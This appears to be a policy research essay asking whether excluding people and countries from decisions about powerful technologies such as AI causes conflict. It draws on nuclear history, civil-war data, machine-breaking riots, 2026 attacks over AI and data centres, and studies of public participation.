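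Most of the nuclear arms race came after the atomic bomb was no longer secret. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. By then the American and Soviet governments each knew what the other was building, so wartime secrecy explains little of this growth. The lack of shared control may explain more, but a government that feared falling behind could have kept building even with a seat on an international board.

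All this evidence comes from a single case, and nobody tried including Stalin. Leaving a country out may also be more dangerous with AI, because that country might have more to fear. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas there is no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful.

### Britain and West Germany

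Allies had much less reason than Stalin to fear an American bomb, so they are a better test of the effect of exclusion alone. In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill full collaboration on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan. But so few Americans knew about the promise that after Roosevelt's death the responsible officials had no authenticated copy of it. Stimson had to ask the British for one, which they sent with a covering note (Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

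Congress didn't know about the promise either when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946. The act barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any other country, including Britain. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill years later that it would not have passed in that form if Congress had known about the wartime agreements. If so, keeping the agreements from Congress helped cut Britain off from American atomic information.

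Resentment played some part in Britain's effort to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a meeting of ministers that he didn't want an American secretary of state to talk to any of his successors the way Byrnes had just talked to him, and that Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost.

But Britain had restarted its programme after Hiroshima, before the McMahon Act, and in December 1945 its government approved a reactor that could make plutonium for bombs. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, traced the decision to an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. The act mainly took away the option of relying on American help and forced British scientists to rediscover what their American colleagues already knew. Britain kept its bombs even after the United States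 resumed full cooperation in 1958.

Under Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, West Germany instead promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. The following year it joined NATO, whose members promise to defend each other. From the late 1950s, West German aircraft and missiles were ready to carry American warheads in a war, but American soldiers kept the warheads until then. In 1966 NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany helped plan how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. The American president still decided whether to use them, but West Germany had a little control because it could keep its own aircraft on the ground.

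Britain and West Germany differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether inclusion kept West Germany from building a bomb or exclusion drove Britain to build one. Britain had won the war, had a permanent seat on the Security Council and could bring home scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. West Germany had been under occupation until 1955, depended on foreign troops to hold back the Soviet army, and would have alarmed its neighbours and Moscow by building a bomb. The United States could also threaten to stop protecting West Germany. Britain and France had the same NATO guarantee from 1949 but built bombs anyway, with France testing one in 1960.

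A seat in the Nuclear Planning Group also can't have been the reason for Adenauer's promise, which he made twelve years before the group existed. In 1957 and 1958, when he doubted that the Americans would risk their cities for Germany, his defence minister held secret talks with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he took power in France. The planning group may have mattered more later, when West Germany had to decide whether to give up the option of a bomb by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 1969.

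## Do people who are shut out of decisions turn to violence?

A government with no say in a decision can build its own weapon or attack somebody else's. Ordinary people have fewer options, but they can riot, take up arms or attack the people they blame. Researchers have little systematic data on violence over technology, so the best evidence comes from studies of civil wars, which compare groups that share power with groups that don't. Exclusion seems to make rebellion two or three times as likely, though most excluded groups don't rebel. Anger about harm, or fear of it, could explain much of the evidence on technology at least as well as anger about having no say.

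### Power and rebellion

The Ethnic Power Relations data set covers the ethnic groups that mattered in national politics in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. A group qualifies if a political organisation claimed to represent it or if the state discriminated against it. Nearly a hundred experts helped judge how much executive power each group's leaders had, such as control of the presidency, the cabinet and the army.

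*Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) compared these judgements with the record of rebellions. It counted a rebellion when fighting between the government and an organisation acting for the group killed at least 25 people in a year. If a group's status changed in the year that fighting broke out, the paper used its status from before the fighting, so that a government's revenge on rebels would not be mistaken for the cause of the rebellion.

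| Position of the group's leaders | Years observed, all groups | Rebellions begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Power in a region only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power, but no deliberate discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Deliberate discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Self-declared separatist rule | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

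Cederman and colleagues treat the groups in the last four rows as excluded because they had no part in central government. On average, these groups had a 0.66% chance per year of starting a rebellion, compared with 0.23% for included groups. But the included groups also contain those that ran the state more or less alone, which by definition couldn't rebel against it. Without them the figure is 0.33%, so excluded groups rebelled about twice as often as groups that shared power. The ratio rises to about three in a statistical model that accounts for factors such as the group's size and the country's wealth.

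Losing power seems more dangerous than never having had it. Groups whose status had fallen in the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to rebel as included groups, and the result hardly changed when the researchers used windows of one to five years. They suggest that a recent loss makes people angry and gives leaders something to promise to reverse. Most people have never had a say over advanced AI, so they can't lose one. But AI could take away power they do have, for example if employers no longer need their work. A great power that fell far behind in AI would also resemble these demoted groups more than a country like Bolivia would.

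The study measures whether groups share executive power rather than whether they have a voice. A group could have free speech, elections and many members of parliament and still count as excluded if none of its leaders held executive power. When Cederman and colleagues added the type of government to their model, democracies were no less likely than autocracies to have ethnic conflicts, which counts against the idea that being heard is enough to prevent violence. However, groups with power only in their own region rebelled no more often than groups that shared national power, so control over their own affairs may provide much of the same protection against rebellion.

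Having no say is also hard to separate from the other disadvantages that come with it. In many of these countries, the groups in power get the government jobs, public services and fair trials, and the police may beat members of other groups. Groups that suffered deliberate discrimination rebelled about one and a half times as often as groups that merely lacked power. Someone left out of a decision about AI doesn't necessarily suffer any of these disadvantages.

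### When sharing power leads to fighting

Groups inside the government started 27 of the 146 rebellions. *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (Wimmer, Cederman and Min, 2009) used the same data to compare whole countries. It found that rebellion was more likely where the state excluded a larger share of the population, but infighting was more likely where a larger number of ethnic elites shared power. Wars of secession were more common in countries where the central government had only a short history of ruling directly. Ethnic diversity by itself made no difference.

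Lebanon's power-sharing system guaranteed the presidency to Maronite Christians. As the Shia share of the population grew, Shia leaders increasingly resented an arrangement that no longer reflected the population. Cederman and colleagues count Shia participation in the civil war that began in 1975 as a case of a power-sharing partner rebelling because it had too little power for its size. A board overseeing advanced AI could have the same problem if it fixed each country's votes at the start and didn't adjust them as the countries changed.

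In Togo, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma had long favoured his own Kabré group. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991, but later that year he and his allies in the army launched a coup. The broader government provoked the violence because it took power from people who were used to having it. Giving more people a say over AI would also take power from the companies and governments that have it now.

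Power-sharing also can't satisfy everyone who claims to speak for a group. Albanian parties were part of Macedonia's government, but Albanian rebels who disliked the arrangement took up arms. An AI agreement between governments could likewise leave many people angry in every country that signed it.

These cases suggest how inclusion can fail, but they don't establish how often it does. There were only 27 rebellions by groups in government, so reclassifying a few would change the results. Only two of the 27 followed a recent loss of power. Groups in government also still rebelled less often than excluded groups, so the danger of infighting is a reason to design shared control carefully rather than avoid it.

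### Grievance and opportunity

In 2003 Fearon and David Laitin argued that grievances are too common to explain something as rare as civil war. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, they found that wars broke out where conditions favored rebels, who faced a poor, weak government and had places to hide, such as mountains. Each $1,000 less in annual income per head was associated with about 41% higher odds that a civil war would start in a given year. Once they took income into account, ethnically diverse countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war.

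Cederman and colleagues reply that diversity is a bad measure of grievance, because a country with twenty groups can share power among all of them while a country with two can exclude one. This seems right, and it is why the Ethnic Power Relations data were an advance. Studies based on an older data set had disagreed about whether political discrimination leads to rebellion, and one study of the 1980s found less rebellion where there was more discrimination. The older data set covered mostly disadvantaged minorities, so it had few groups in power to compare them with.

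But the newer results suggest that opportunity may matter a lot too. The model's coefficients imply that a group ten times as large has about twice the odds of rebelling, and that a country ten times as rich has less than half the odds of a rebellion. A large group can recruit more fighters, though its exclusion may also cause more outrage. If wealth protects countries from rebellion, a civil war over AI is unlikely in the United States, even if its people have very little say in decisions about it.

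Neither study shows that exclusion *causes* rebellion. A government might exclude groups it already expects to cause trouble, which would make exclusion look more dangerous than it is. It might also give dangerous groups a share of power to keep them quiet, in which case simple comparisons would understate the risk of exclusion. In *Who Inherits the State?* (2016), Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Lars-Erik Cederman tried to address this problem by using differences between British and French colonial rule. These differences affected who held power after independence, for reasons that had little to do with later threats. They found that exclusion still raised the risk of conflict, and by more than simple comparisons suggest.

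This is better evidence of cause than the earlier studies offer. It assumes that colonial rule affected later rebellions only by shaping who held power, but colonial rule affected many other things. It also covers only former colonies. Still, it points in the same direction as the global data, so exclusion probably causes some civil wars.

Even so, excluded groups started no rebellion in more than 99% of the years that researchers observed them. If an excluded group's chance of rebelling stayed at 0.66% a year, it would have a 6% chance of rebelling within ten years and a 33% chance within sixty. The same calculation gives 3% and 18% for a group that shares power. Some groups rebel repeatedly, so the share that never rebel is probably higher than these figures imply.

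The difference over ten years, about 3 percentage points, is a rough real-world counterpart to h₁ − h₀, the extra chance of a hostile response. It is much smaller than the invented 20 points used earlier. But a rebellion needs fighters, weapons and money, and hostility over a technology can take much easier forms, such as one person attacking a house with a bottle of petrol.

### The machine-breakers

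The Luddites were English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811 and destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had worked on frames all their lives. They objected to low pay and to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, rather than to the frames themselves. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth feared that machines would replace them altogether.

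The Luddites had also tried legal methods. The Yorkshire men had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws against the machines, and Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. The knitters backed a bill to regulate their trade in 1812, and it failed in the House of Lords. Trade unions were illegal, and few workers could vote. But Parliament acted quickly against the Luddites, making it a capital crime to break a frame. This fits the idea that people turn to violence when nobody will listen. But food was also expensive and war had cut off much of the export trade, so the workers had reasons to be desperate that no petition could have fixed.

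The riots of 1830 allow a better test, because they hit some places and not others. In around 3,000 incidents, farm workers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, burned barns and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The machines separated grain from straw, a job that had given the workers much of their winter work. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms and farm equipment to find out which parishes had threshing machines.

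About 26% of parishes with threshing machines had riots, compared with about 14% of parishes without them. Machines might have spread first in places that were already restless, so Caprettini and Voth also looked at which land was good for wheat, the crop for which the machines were most useful. Soil and climate determine how well wheat grows, regardless of whether workers are restless. Places with good wheat land had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines caused unrest. The effect was weaker where workers could find jobs in nearby industry.

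We can learn more from these results about the effects of harm than about the effects of exclusion. Hardly any farm workers in these parishes could vote, and landowners didn't consult them about buying machines. The loss of winter work can explain why some parishes rioted and others didn't, but exclusion can't, because it was much the same in both groups. Workers with a vote might have found a peaceful way to complain about the machines, but the study couldn't test this because it had no such workers to compare.

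The rioters gained something from violence. Machine-breaking slowed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote. But the Act didn't give farm workers the vote, and by then the courts had hanged 19 people for their part in the riots and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

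### Attacks over AI in 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors say the attacker was a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break in with a chair (Courthouse News). Prosecutors also allege that he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

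The man charged in the Altman attack has not been convicted. The district attorney called the attack an attempt on Altman's life (Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026)). The man's public defender called it "a property crime at best" and said he was having an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to the Associated Press (2026). At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now getting treatment, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for August.

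Four days before the attack on Altman's house, Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, found that somebody had fired 13 rounds into his home. He had recently backed a data centre in his district, and a note under his doormat read "No Data Centers", according to the Miami Herald. If the shooter left the note, it makes the motive fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether the shooter lived nearby or had ever tried to influence the decision.

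The same newspaper describes a dispute in Saline Township, Michigan, where OpenAI and Oracle wanted a huge data centre for their Stargate project. Local people used the official channel, and their representatives on the township board voted against rezoning the farmland. The dispute ended in a settlement, and construction went ahead anyway. In May 2026 the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned over death threats. The threats went to members of the board that had tried to refuse the data centre, rather than to the companies.

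*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings in other places. But most opposition to data centres is peaceful, and it often works. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted at least 142 groups in 24 states organising against data centres. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In its next report, it put the figure at $98 billion for roughly the next three months.

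Most of the $64 billion was in projects that were delayed rather than cancelled, and a project can run late for many reasons. A company that sells security services also has some incentive to make the opposition look strong. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people attack officials because they have no other way to stop a data centre, since residents have stopped quite a few. The threats and shootings came when local opposition was more successful than ever, although people in a town that lost may take little comfort from successes elsewhere.

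AI is only one target of violence against technology. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, describes scattered arson and sabotage attacks in Europe and North America, and says that the phenomenon is decades old but increasingly visible. In 2020 people in Britain destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts, many because they wrongly believed that 5G signals helped to spread COVID-19. In October 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, which compares the anti-AI attacks so far with the way earlier terrorist causes began.

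### Harm with nobody to blame

One explanation from terrorism research is that violence becomes likely when people believe a technology is harming them and see no legitimate way to get redress. Either belief can be mistaken. This is close to the claim that exclusion leads to conflict, but it requires both conditions. People with no say in a technology would be unlikely to attack anyone if they thought it was harmless or that they could get compensation for the harm.

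AI might be especially likely to meet both conditions because it can do serious harm without any one person having clearly decided to do it (an *accountability gap*). Suppose a computer system wrongly refuses someone's disability benefits. The programmers finished months ago and have never heard of the claimant. The official who bought the system didn't choose to refuse this claim, and the clerk who sends the letter can't explain the decision, so the claimant has nobody to argue with. On this account, some people in that position will pick a target they can see and reach, such as a chief executive, a data centre or the councillor who voted for it. If executives hire bodyguards, attackers may move on to people who can't afford them.

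Courts, unions and regulators took decades to adapt to earlier machines. If AI changes people's lives much faster, more of them will find that no institution is ready to deal with their complaint. Companies may add to the problem by telling people that nothing can stop AI. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) cites experts who say this kind of talk can create a sense of desperation.

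The explanation is plausible, but it is presented as a theoretical framework, not a test. It rests on historical analogies and a few recent incidents, mostly from rich Western countries, and makes no prediction about the timing or number of attacks. One objection is that hundreds of millions of people have some complaint about AI, yet almost none of them attack anyone. The reply is that being harmed and shut out of decisions is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that other factors determine which few people act.

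That reply makes the theory hard to refute. If people who are shut out stay peaceful, some other condition for violence may be missing. If someone with a good way to complain turns violent, one could still say that the attacker felt ignored, since only the attacker's belief matters. A fair test would have to measure those beliefs in a large number of people before any violence, then see whether those who felt shut out were more likely to turn violent than others who were just as worried about AI. Because violent attackers are so rare, the study would need an enormous sample or a substitute measure, such as support for violence.

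The accountability gap also explains some of the targets better than others. It could explain why an angry resident would threaten a township treasurer who had little power over the project. It does less to explain an attack on Altman, because OpenAI's leaders do decide which models to train, and someone who wanted to stop the company would already know whom to blame.

### Fear of the technology

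The man accused of attacking Altman's house had written online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If that was his motive, he may have been reacting to what he thought AI would do rather than to his lack of a say in it. In that case, a public hearing would not have made him less afraid if OpenAI had still trained its next model afterward, but shutting down the company would have removed his reason to attack, even if OpenAI had consulted nobody.

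Having a say could still matter indirectly to someone convinced that the technology will kill everyone. People who think they might win the next vote have something to lose by turning violent, while people who expect everyone to die soon, with no vote coming, may feel that they don't. Fear would then be the motive for violence, and exclusion would remove a reason for restraint. But a say only helps if it comes with a real chance of winning, and someone this convinced might see anything short of a veto as further exclusion.

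His lawyers' account suggests another explanation, which is that he was psychotic. If so, OpenAI's decisions and the lack of public input may explain little, even if the debate around him influenced the content of his psychosis. A court might rule on what he did without determining his motive.

The Indianapolis shooting is a more plausible example of violence about a decision, because it came soon after one and the note was about data centres. But that decision had much more public input than most decisions about AI. Gibson was an elected councillor, and residents had been protesting against the project. Whoever fired the shots was on the losing side of a local political fight, which isn't quite the same as having no part in it. Similar violence might well have followed a referendum that the shooter's side lost.

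The cases of 2026 are too few, and their motives too uncertain, to show that exclusion from decisions about AI causes violence. The civil war studies provide much stronger evidence that exclusion can cause violence, but they concern organised groups that wanted to take over a state or leave it. People who oppose AI have no such groups. Most of humanity has no say over AI, and the people excluded have no common leaders, territory or army.

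Violence can also cause exclusion. Saline Township lost an elected official when Zink resigned because of threats. Other officials may respond by holding fewer public meetings or by treating everyone who turns up angry as a danger. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat. Residents who came to complain about noise or electricity bills and were met by police would have more reason to think that nobody was listening.

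## Does giving people a say reduce conflict over a technology?

If excluding people from decisions causes conflict, including them should reduce it. Experiments partly support this. People accept a decision more readily when they, or other members of the public, had a say in it. Real disputes mostly fit the same pattern, but organisers tend to involve the public where agreement was likely anyway, and people who didn't take part may stay as angry as before. Giving people a say can also make them angrier if it doesn't change anything.

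### Experiments on being heard

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which 179 students received a goal for how much work to do on a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. The researchers also varied whether students got relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

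Students who spoke before the goal was set gave the highest ratings for fairness. Those who spoke afterwards gave lower ratings, but still higher than those who had no say. Receiving relevant information also raised the ratings. Feeling in control of the goal explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so people seem to value being heard even when it is too late to change the goal.

This is weak evidence that a company can reduce conflict by consulting the public after it has made up its mind, because the stakes were tiny and rating a procedure as unfair is very different from fighting it. Other experiments found that an empty hearing can backfire. Robert Folger reported this "frustration effect" in 1977, and again with colleagues in 1979. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) explains that people who could speak without affecting the result rated the procedure as less fair than people who couldn't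 speak, perhaps because they saw the invitation as a "sham".

Menke also describes two studies from the 1980s in which people liked having a say even when it gave them little or no influence. In Menke's own experiment, 104 students imagined themselves as package sorters going through a performance review, and could write comments on it. They rated the procedure fairer if they had reason to think the comments would count, and if the manager treated the employee well.

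These results could be consistent if having a say raises people's hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader argued in 2014 that people who have a voice in a decision expect to get what they want. A single polite hearing might then please people, while repeated hearings that never change anything would keep disappointing them. That would fit the residents of New Haven, whose long experience of empty meetings led them to demand control.

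Most people will never attend a hearing about advanced AI, so it matters whether they care that other members of the public did. In 2003 Joseph Arvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space exploration. Everyone got the same facts about the risks and benefits, but some read that NASA had relied on experts, and others that it had relied equally on experts and active public participation. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a 2008 National Academies review, reports that the second group was significantly more supportive of the decision and of similar future missions. The two groups ranked the generator's risks similarly, so being told about public participation made the decision more acceptable without making the technology seem safer.

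### What happened in 239 environmental decisions

Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford collected case studies of 239 American environmental decisions with public involvement and scored how well each process met several goals. In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (2001), they report that 61% of the cases with enough information scored high on resolving conflict and 21% scored low. The processes were less successful at building trust, with 45% scoring high and 41% scoring low.

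These scores cover only the people who took part. About half the cases were negotiations or other small groups that tried to reach agreement, and the rest were mostly hearings, workshops and advisory committees. The small groups were better at settling disputes among their members, but those members were less representative of the general public and less likely to ask for the public's views. In 36% of the 73 small-group cases that resolved a conflict, agreement was possible, or at least easier, because the group excluded somebody, dissenters walked out, or everyone avoided a difficult issue.

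Giving only some of the affected groups a say can merely delay the conflict. In the early 1990s, American regulators, businesses and environmental groups, who had often been opponents, negotiated rules for cleaner petrol. The plan was probably cheaper and more satisfactory to all of them than what the usual process would have produced. But nobody had consulted drivers, who would have to pay for it, and a hearing in Milwaukee drew what one account called "tremendous anger".

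Near Rochester, New York, an 11-member task force reached consensus on how to control the number of deer. Protesters came to the press conference, opponents got a court order that delayed the plan, and someone later left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

The National Academies conclude in a review that more participation improves results on average but sometimes makes them worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the review's warning that some agencies have used participation to "divert the energy of the public" from dissent into safer activities. The National Academies considered this counterproductive in the long run.

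Participation also seems to improve people's ratings and reported trust more reliably than their behaviour. Laura Langbein surveyed 152 people who had taken part in making 14 US Environmental Protection Agency regulations, eight of them negotiated and six written in the conventional way. Participants rated the negotiated regulations better on 13 of 15 measures, including whether they could survive a challenge in court, but those regulations led to just as many lawsuits. Similarly, people involved in 20 estuaries with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and fairness than people in 10 estuaries without one, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. Lawsuits and cooperation matter more than ratings for judging whether participation reduces conflict.

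### Choosing the easy cases

Organisers can make participation look more effective than it is by using it where people were likely to agree anyway. American law encourages that choice by requiring the head of an agency to consider, before negotiating a regulation, whether the negotiators are reasonably likely to reach a consensus.

Suppose there are 200 disputes, half of them easy and half hard. With or without public participation, 80% of the easy ones end in agreement, and 20% of the hard ones. Organisers invite the public into 75 easy disputes and 25 hard ones:

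- With participation, 60 easy disputes and 5 hard ones end in agreement, or 65 out of 100.
- Without participation, 20 easy disputes and 15 hard ones end in agreement, or 35 out of 100.

Participation seems to almost double the rate of agreement, although in this example it has no effect at all.

Selection can also make participation look useless, because an agency may turn to the public only once a dispute has become so bitter that nothing else works. The National Academies suggest that the estuaries in the participatory programme may have cooperated less because they had harder problems to begin with. Another bias is that people who like public participation are more likely to study it. Beierle and Cayford found that their collection leaned somewhat towards successes, but concluded that this didn't change their main findings.

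Arvai's small experiment deserves some weight alongside hundreds of real cases because random assignment avoids the selection problem. But it measured opinions about a space mission, in a setting where no one would have resorted to lawsuits or sabotage.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada, Finland and Sweden

Nuclear waste is a case with much higher stakes. Three countries tried to find a place to bury spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Two of them gave the host municipality real power to refuse.

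| | Yucca Mountain, United States | Olkiluoto, Finland | Forsmark, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | In 1987 Congress ordered officials to study only this site | The waste company studied several sites | The waste company first asked for volunteers, then turned to places with nuclear facilities |
| Power to refuse | Nevada could object, but Congress could overrule it | The municipality had a veto | The municipality had a veto, with a narrow exception |
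| Local answer | Nevada objected in 2002, and Congress overruled it | The council of Eurajoki voted yes in 2000 | The council of Östhammar voted yes in 2020 |
| Result | The Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010 | The government licensed construction in 2015 | The government approved the project in 2022, and construction began in 2025 |

Nevadans call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill". Congress had planned to compare several sites in detail, and Nevada had too few members of Congress to block the change. The state fought the project in court and in Washington for decades, and the government spent roughly $15 billion without burying any waste there.

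In Sweden, too, local people protested when the waste company drilled test holes in the 1980s, so the company later asked municipalities to volunteer. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, let it do preliminary studies and then held referendums. Storuman voted no in 1995 and Malå in 1997, and the company left each time.

The veto may not explain the difference in outcomes, because the sites differed in many other ways. Olkiluoto and Forsmark already had nuclear power stations, so many local people worked in the industry and some of the waste was already there. Nevada has no nuclear power station, and the US government had tested nuclear weapons there for decades. Money mattered as well. The Swedish industry promised up to 2 billion kronor for development in the two finalist municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that *didn't* get the waste. Finns and Swedes also tend to trust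 their governments more than Americans do.

Nye County, Nevada, where Yucca Mountain is, has been much more supportive of the project than the state government, so whether the host agreed depends on which government counts as the host. In New Mexico, a repository for waste from nuclear weapons work opened near Carlsbad in 1999, although the state had no veto. Local leaders had wanted the project, partly because potash mining was in decline.

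The veto still probably helped in Sweden. People in Storuman and Malå could let the company study their land without committing themselves, and their refusal ended the dispute. But this worked because the company could go elsewhere. Superintelligence or a cooler climate would affect countries whether or not they agreed to it. If every country had a veto over such a technology, one refusal would stop it for everyone, and the countries that wanted it would have a grievance.

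### Two projects with wider reach

Researchers at Harvard University ran into this problem with SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment). According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the experiment was meant to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere, as background for possible future solar geoengineering. Harvard set up an external advisory committee for it in 2019. The team planned a balloon test over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, to prepare for a later flight that would release a small number of particles.

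In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" for allowing the project, The Harvard Crimson reported. Swedish environmental groups also objected. In response, the advisory committee planned a "listening-based engagement activity" in Sweden, and the Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind the experiment, supported suspending flights there until the public had been properly involved. The balloon never flew, and Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024.

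Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and indigenous residents. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, gave a different reason for ending the project. According to Scientific American, he told a reporter that it was time to focus on "other innovative research avenues". Both explanations may be true, since years of delay can make other research more attractive.

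The timing was clearly poor, because the committee planned to listen to Swedes only after they had objected to a flight a few months away. But earlier talks might not have won over the Saami Council. It later said that the attempt to develop technology for manipulating the atmosphere stood in stark contrast to its principles, and a better-designed balloon test wouldn't have answered that objection.

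The objectors won without violence or a legal veto, but they could only stop people who were willing to listen. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched two balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone. Mexico's government found out afterwards and announced a ban. Public objections could make a later conflict over the climate more likely if they stop cautious university researchers but not companies like Make Sunsets.

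In Burkina Faso, the international group Target Malaria did most of what advocates of participation recommend, but the government still shut it down. The group hopes eventually to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria by using a *gene drive*, a genetic change that spreads through a population much faster than normal inheritance allows. Because these mosquitoes cross borders, a gene drive released in one country could affect many others.

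Target Malaria had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and was still testing mosquitoes without a gene drive. Target Malaria (2025) says it had permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from an ethics committee, and the agreement of the villages where it worked. On 11 August 2025 it released about 16,000 modified males in Souroukoudingan village.

A week later, police searched the scientists and their cars and sealed the laboratories, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). Four days later, the government ended the project. It also sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

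The project had not bypassed the state, since the ministry that ended it also supervised the biosafety agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier. The country had a popular uprising in 2014 and two military coups in 2022, and the officers in power had reasons to be suspicious of a foreign project. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* reports that the Gates Foundation funded the project and Imperial College London led it. The villagers' agreement couldn't bind these officers, and an agreement with the previous government might not have either.

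More engagement with national politicians might have helped, though Target Malaria says it engaged actively with the authorities. Think Global Health reports that the group continues to work with regulators and communities in Uganda but currently has no plans to release mosquitoes there. That avoids another confrontation, but if the technique would have worked, it also means more deaths from malaria, which still kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them African children.

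### Asking the public about AI

AI companies have begun to ask the public for input, but mostly on how their products should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which more than 1,000 people from around the world compared possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. The preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others.

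This was closer to a survey than a deliberation, and OpenAI both wrote the questions and decided which answers to accept. The 2008 review described the power to define the questions as "critical", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A person who thought OpenAI should stop training larger models could not express that view by ranking a chatbot's replies.

Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which gives ordinary people balanced information and lets them question experts and talk in small groups. In a forum in late 2024, people from several countries, including India and Nigeria, discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants were comfortable with agents remembering past conversations, as long as users know about this and can control it. The lab held another forum on agents in November 2025 with several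 companies, and the participants came from the United States and India. The companies can use the results as they like.

Taiwan's government acted on such a process in 2024. That March, it invited 447 people, drawn from those who had answered text messages sent to 200,000 random phone numbers, to discuss fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They supported making platforms check who their advertisers were and share responsibility for the harm. In July, Taiwan passed a law that included duties of this kind. The subject was easier than superintelligence because hardly anyone defends fraud.

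We can't tell from any of these exercises whether the wider public came to trust AI developers more, or whether any of their opponents became less hostile. The best recent evidence on acceptance concerns other subjects. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, looks at public deliberation in California, Bowling Green in Kentucky, and Fort Collins in Colorado, and finds that Americans are willing to take part and to accept the outcomes. But Lukensmeyer is an advocate who has spent much of her career organising such events, and her choice of three cases is open to the same selection bias as the older studies.

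Deliberation doesn't always bring people closer together. The National Academies describe experiments with the Stanford method in which groups were as likely to become more polarised as less. Participants learned a lot and came to agree more about how the options related to each other, such as which one was the compromise. That might make a vote on AI more orderly without making the losing side any happier with the result.

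A developer could test whether giving people a say reduces conflict over AI by letting randomly chosen towns vote on a planned data centre while only consulting others, then comparing the number of lawsuits, threats and protests in the two groups. Letting the public decide whether to train a model would be a more relevant test, but no leading company has offered that.

### What kind of say helps

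Involving people early has fairly consistent support. The National Academies' *Practice*, another chapter of the 2008 review, concludes that participation is more likely to succeed when the people affected help define the problem and design the process. A company that asks people how its finished model should behave is involving them after it has decided to build the model.

Influence over the result probably matters even more, since a hearing without it is a sham. But the frustration effect is a laboratory finding, and the Nordic vetoes came with nuclear jobs and money, so it is hard to say how much influence people need. A company that can't promise to follow public advice could at least say beforehand what the advice might change, which should keep people from expecting too much.

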